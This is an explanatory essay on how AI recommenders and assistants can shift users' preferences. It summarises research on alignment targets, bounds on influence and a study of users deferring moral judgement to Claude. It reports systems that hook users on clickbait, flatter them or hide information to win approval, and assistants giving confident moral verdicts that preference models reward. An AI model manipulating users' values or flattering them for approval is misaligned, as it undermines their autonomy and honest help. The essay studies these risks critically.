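| All clickbait | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |

The app should show her news if it follows her initial preferences, but clickbait if it follows her final preferences or the ones she holds at each step. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

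If we replace the clickbait with opera, every sum in the table stays the same. The woman at first sees no value in opera, then hears one aria, and from then on values opera at 3 and news at 0. Most people would be pleased that she had discovered opera, even if they wished she still read the news, but few would be pleased that she had got hooked on clickbait. We therefore can't tell from the sums which change is welcome. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own example, in which a new story about the same numbers can make a sinister influence look desirable.

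A designer could add more detail to the model, such as whether the woman noticed something in the music or merely got used to it. This would help, but the designer would still have to decide how much better one kind of change is than the other.

The result also depends on how far ahead the system plans. An app that considers only the next item shows the woman news, because 1 is more than 0. If it plans two items ahead, it shows her clickbait, because 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. A system that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it.

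Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable fix. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, people enjoy the clickbait at first but then lose trust in the recommendations. A system that plans only a short way ahead keeps serving it, while one that plans further ahead takes the lost trust into account. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what the best policy would be, including the three in the table above.

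| What the system aims for | What it shows the woman | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: score each item by her preferences at that moment | Clickbait | It rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward: score everything by her last preferences | Clickbait | It ignores what she wanted before she changed |
| Initial reward: score everything by her first preferences | News | It can lock in old preferences, and can also push her away from them |
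| Natural shifts reward: score each item by the preferences she would have had without the system | News, if she wouldn't have changed | It can't count an improvement that needed the system's help, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward: use real-time scores, but leave her preferences to develop as they would have without the system | News, if she wouldn't have changed | It may allow little except doing nothing |
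| Myopic reward: consider only the next item | News | It can still influence her in a single step, and it makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward: score everything by the preferences the designers think are correct | Whatever those preferences favour | The designers have to know which preferences are correct |
| ParetoUD: do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences she could have | It depends on what inaction means | It may allow only inaction |

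Some of these are close to what companies already do. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the real-time version, because each click comes from the person as she is at that moment. Many chatbots learn from people's choices between finished answers, which resembles the final version. A chatbot can win these comparisons by helping people, but also by flattering them or hiding information from them.

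A system scored by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing the preferences that determine its score, but it may work against a later change for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the designers learn his preferences, the system will keep showing him more conspiracy theories. If he later stops believing them by chance, it will try to convince him again. Asking him about his preferences again every month may not help, since while he is a believer he will say he wants to remain one.

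A system that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also cause those preferences to change. Carroll and colleagues adapt one of Parfit's examples, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that acts on this preference encourages him to write. Once he is living as a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps him writing because his younger self would have approved.

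The last entry in the table is the researchers' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, and a policy π has it if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing and EU_θ is a policy's expected total score by the preferences in state of mind θ. So no self the person could become would rather the system had stayed out of her life. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another.

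Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions of alignment either encourage influence people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be of much use. Rules for weighing a person's earlier and later selves fail in similar ways, but here the system can also influence which later self the person becomes. The researchers are still hopeful, because people often help their friends through changes in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

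### Would better information settle it?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for an assistant that helps with everything, because they change over time and vary with context. According to the paper, it is unclear what it would mean to align a system with someone once her preferences have changed.

The system could go by the person's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. This works well for derived changes. If a family stops buying a brand of fish because of a false rumour, a grocery assistant can tell them the truth and see whether they still want to avoid the brand.

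But better information doesn't resolve a genuine change of values, because a person's earlier and later selves can both be well informed and still disagree. Paul the artist and the banker he could become might both know exactly what each life is like, and the designers would still have to choose whose values the system should follow.

Informing someone can also change her preferences. The woman with the app has to listen to some opera to know what it is like, and in the example listening is what changes her preferences. If we count her preference after the aria as the informed one, we have already sided with her later self, but before the aria she wasn't fully informed.

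Tan and colleagues suggest that a system with a narrow job should follow standards specific to that job, and that a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would have to agree on these standards. A good human assistant who noticed that her employer had stopped ordering meat would ask him before cancelling the standing order with the butcher. She also wouldn't try to talk him into vegetarianism to make the shopping easier.

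This gives designers some guidance even if nobody knows which self should count. It helps less when the assistant suspects the change is bad. If their employer were being drawn into a cult, some good assistants would book his next retreat and others would refuse, and the ideal alone doesn't tell us who is right.

### Learning from people who waver or change

Engineers have more modest remedies too, and each depends on an assumption about why people's choices vary.

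One is to allow for noise. As Tan and colleagues explain, the most common model assumes that people usually choose what they prefer but sometimes slip. The probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is how much the person can expect to get out of the choice and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Setting β at 1, someone who picks steak over fish three times out of four must value steak more by ln 3, or about 1.1 units. The occasional fish doesn't confuse the system.

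Treating variation as noise is right for someone who wavers around a stable preference, as some people in the kidney-allocation study probably did. But suppose Joan had steak at her first twenty dinners and fish at the next twenty. She chose each half the time, so the system infers that she values steak and fish equally. At dinner forty-one, it will offer her steak as readily as fish, although she no longer wants steak. The system makes this mistake because it treats all variation in her choices as noise.

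It also assumes that people's mistakes follow a simple pattern. Tan and colleagues object that many mistakes are systematic, such as choosing differently when only the wording of the options changes. They cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that if we knew only what a person did, and preferred simple explanations, we couldn't even rule out that she was getting the opposite of what she wanted every time.

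Another remedy is to give recent choices more weight. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that updates its picture of the user by a moving average:

Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)Mₜ + λVₜ

Here M is the assistant's estimate of the user's values, V is her actual values, and λ is how quickly the assistant learns. If λ is 0.1 and her values change suddenly, the estimate takes seven steps to move halfway to the new values and 22 steps to move nine tenths of the way. If λ is 0.5, it moves halfway in one step, but a single unusual choice then also makes up half of the estimate, so the assistant will recommend a lot of ham to a vegetarian who bought some for a guest.

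An average that updates faster would have adjusted sooner when Joan went off steak. It would also adjust just as quickly to the young recruit joining his gang as it did to Colin turning away from bacon. Designers could recommend it for everything only if they assumed that people's later preferences deserve to replace their earlier ones.

Designers can also model a person who is still finding out what she likes. Say a woman is choosing between two coffees at a new café. On average, she would rate the first 6 out of 10 and the second 8, but the barista burned her only cup of the second, and she has ordered the first ever since. A system that treated her orders as her preferences would always recommend the first coffee. If its designers had accounted for how little she has tried, it might suggest that she try the second again.

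This assumes that there is already a fact about how much she would enjoy each coffee and she only has to discover it. That seems fair for coffee, but it fits Jane less well, because her enjoyment of symphonies doesn't exist until she has learned how to listen. An assistant that picks the recordings she practises on helps form her taste, and a model in which she merely discovers that taste leaves out the assistant's influence.

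### Regret and a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how they may do so. Within those limits, a system should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being.

One limit is reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

In this formula, τ is everything that happened up to time T, and θ_T is the person's preferences at that time. D measures how much she then wishes things had gone differently, and ε is the most regret the designers will tolerate.

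This rules out an app that leaves people feeling they have wasted the evening. But it allows the clickbait in the example, because after three pieces the woman scores them at 9, would score three news reports at 0, and has no regrets. It also allows opera and turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran point out that the result depends on when we ask, and mention requiring endorsement over a longer period instead. That would rule out changes that people come to regret, but not changes that make them permanently content.

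Another limit, bounded influence, compares the person with how she would have turned out under some baseline policy π₀:

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

ΣΔₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

Δ is the distance between a user's expected preferences under the system's policy π and under the baseline. B is a budget for the sum of these distances over time, and δ is a limit that applies at each step. Suppose a woman's liking for clickbait would stay at 2 out of 10 without the app, but with the app it starts at 2 and rises to 3, 4 and 5 over three weeks. The distances are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so the app fails if its budget is 5.

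Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast a person changes, but their formula limits how far she can be from the baseline. If δ is 3, the app may raise her liking by three points overnight, but a rise of half a point a week breaks the rule in the seventh week. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. A love of opera that adds two points and lasts a year uses 104 points, while a craze that adds five points for a fortnight uses only 10.

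The formula also compares expected preferences, so an app that was equally likely to make someone a fanatic for either of two parties could leave the average unchanged and pass. Ruth's hypnotist passed the averaging test in the same way. Designers could fix these flaws, for example by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes and limiting the change from one step to the next. But a better measure of distance would still treat clickbait and opera alike, because the preferences of the woman in the example change by the same amount in both cases.

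Another proposal by Kanwal and Tran might separate them. They say a system shouldn't add to the factual mistakes behind a person's preferences. If the woman likes clickbait because she believes its false claims, the app fails this test. But clickbait can be truthful, like a video of a cat falling off a piano. She would then have to ask what she gets out of it, and whether anything in it deserves the attention she used to give to the news.

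### Compared with what?

Limiting a system's influence requires a baseline to measure that influence against, and it is hard to say what an uninfluenced person would be like. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with doing nothing, but acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. For a news app, it could mean showing a blank screen, a list of stories in date order, or a newspaper's front page.

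What counts as doing nothing can change whether ParetoUD allows an action. Suppose doing nothing means that the woman sees a front page of ordinary news, worth 3 to her by her initial preferences and 0 by her changed ones. Clickbait scores 0 by her initial preferences, which is worse than doing nothing, so ParetoUD forbids it. Now suppose doing nothing means a blank screen, worth 0 to her by either set of preferences. Clickbait scores 0 by her initial preferences and 9 by her changed ones, so it is never worse than the blank screen. No other selection is better by one set of preferences without being worse by the other, so ParetoUD allows clickbait. Although ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight rules, it then lets the app get her hooked because she was initially indifferent to clickbait.

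Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the context. For some systems it may be the least possible intervention, but a teaching program should perhaps be compared with a human tutor, who also changes what pupils care about. They add that leaving people alone isn't a good enough standard when their existing preferences involve harm, such as addiction or discrimination.

Leaving people alone doesn't free them from influence either. Without the app, the woman would still see adverts and hear what her friends were watching, and her friends might have apps of their own. Joan's drift and the official's slide into doing favours for friends would both belong to the baseline. If a program taught Jane to hear what is good in a symphony, that would count as influence. A baseline can help show whether the system caused a change, but it doesn't show whether the change was drift, value adoption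 or corruption.

Ammann, who judged changes by how far people direct them, warned that designers can also do harm by keeping people's preferences as they are, perhaps to avoid blame, because blocking a legitimate change wrongs a person just as causing an illegitimate one does. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. If the chatbot learns what he approves of and sticks to it, it may encourage those habits when he would otherwise have come to question them.

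Tomašev and colleagues work out how large such an effect could be in their model. The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her with strength α, while experience pulls her towards the values that suit her circumstances with strength w. If those circumstances change at a steady speed v, she ends up behind them by

v × (α + λ)/(λw)

With the default settings of their simulations (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05), this distance is 40v, twice what it would be without the assistant's pull. If the assistant learned five times as fast, the distance would fall to 24v. The gap between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them is v/λ however hard the assistant pulls, so she can't judge whether it is holding her back by how well it seems to know her.

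These figures come from equations, not from data on people, and the model assumes that keeping up with one's circumstances is good. Someone who stayed kind while her society became crueller would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say that they aren't making ethical claims, and that resisting what society is doing is sometimes morally necessary.

The harm is easy to miss in a real case. Suppose that in the year Colin was reading about pigs, his assistant had gone by his shopping history, offering him bacon recipes and, when he asked about farming, the reassuring kind of article he used to like. He might have taken ten more years to change his mind, or never changed it. If he never did, a test for regret would miss the harm, because he wouldn't have become the person who could see what was wrong.

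### Asking an assistant who is right

There is little evidence about how much assistants affect people's values in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, language models rated the conversations and summarised groups of them.

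Sharma and colleagues call a value judgement distorted when it isn't authentic to the person's values, by which they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the forest matters, but as she talks to an assistant she comes under pressure, without noticing, to think that economic needs should come first.

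A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion, or how far users handed their moral judgements to the assistant. They rated a conversation as mild if the user occasionally asked for the assistant's view on a question of values. They rated it as moderate if the user regularly treated the assistant as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether she was a good person. They rated it as severe if the user systematically left moral judgement to the assistant, for example by saying that she trusted only its ethical guidance.

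Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, which would be 150 to 1,500 in the sample. The researchers also examined 7,883 conversations they had rated moderate or severe. Users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The assistant replied with confident verdicts, calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely argued. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

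The researchers found no case in which a value judgement had become distorted, but they could have detected one only if the user had recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. They would have missed anyone who had taken on the assistant's values without noticing.

The ratings are fairly rough. A smaller model first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant. It kept almost 90% of the relevant ones in tests, so it probably lost about a tenth. A larger model then rated the rest, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is less impressive on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

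Small errors also matter more when events are rare. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 is severe, and the model wrongly rates one in 2,000 of the others as severe. About half of its severe ratings would then be wrong. The range the researchers report is therefore better evidence that severe conversations are uncommon than of their exact frequency.

Handing over a judgement is also different from having one's values distorted, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deference isn't a problem in itself. A woman might ask the assistant whether she treated her sister badly, get a firm yes with reasons, think about it for a week and agree. She may have learned something, as Jane does from her teacher. Another woman might get the same answer and repeat it to her family without considering the reasons. Researchers couldn't tell these cases apart from a single transcript. They would have to talk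 to both women later.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This is the most worrying result for designers. Engineers train assistants with preference models, which predict which of two answers people will like better. Sharma and colleagues also tested one that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to distort.

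The researchers acknowledge that people may simply have a strong wish to defer. Whatever the reason, training an assistant on approval alone may teach it to give verdicts. It could instead ask the woman what she thinks she owes her sister and let her work out the answer, but she might well give that reply a thumbs-down.
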